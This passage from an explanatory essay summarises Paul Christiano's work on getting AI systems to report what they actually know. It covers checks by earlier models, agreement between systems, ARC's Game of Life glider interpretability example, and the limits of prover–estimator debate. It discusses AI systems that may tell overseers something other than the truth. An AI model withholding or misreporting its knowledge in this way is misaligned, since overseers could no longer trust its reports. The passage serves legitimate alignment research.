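Using only accessible information has its own drawbacks. A company that judged every decision by quick tests of easily measured results would let its equipment decay and lose its customers' goodwill. Christiano expects people who restrict their AI systems in this way to lose out to systems that use all the information they have.

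He suggests several approaches, without much confidence in any of them. An earlier version of a system might help to check a later one. For two systems that can't communicate, the truth might be the easiest answer to agree on. Training might also favour systems that do less computing, since working out the truth and then deciding what to say takes an extra step.

Another approach is to look for the knowledge inside the system. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple case. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. Scientists who see only the readings from a few sensors train a model to predict those readings. The model reproduces a surprisingly common pattern of readings at two sensors, A and B, so the scientists expect something inside it to correspond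 to gliders. The paper proposes looking for a rough argument that explains why the model produces this pattern so often. If the argument reflects gliders moving from A to B, the scientists can use it to find where the model represents them.

Prover–estimator debate makes progress on a different part of the problem, because it could let a principal rely on some long arguments that she can't check in full. Those arguments still have to end in claims that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data, and debate verifies only the first kind. A bank may trust its formula for predicting which borrowers will repay only because the formula has worked on 100,000 loans, so a debater may have no further argument to offer for it. Christiano doubts that debate could be a complete solution, because he expects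 AI systems eventually to acquire knowledge that no debate would bring out.
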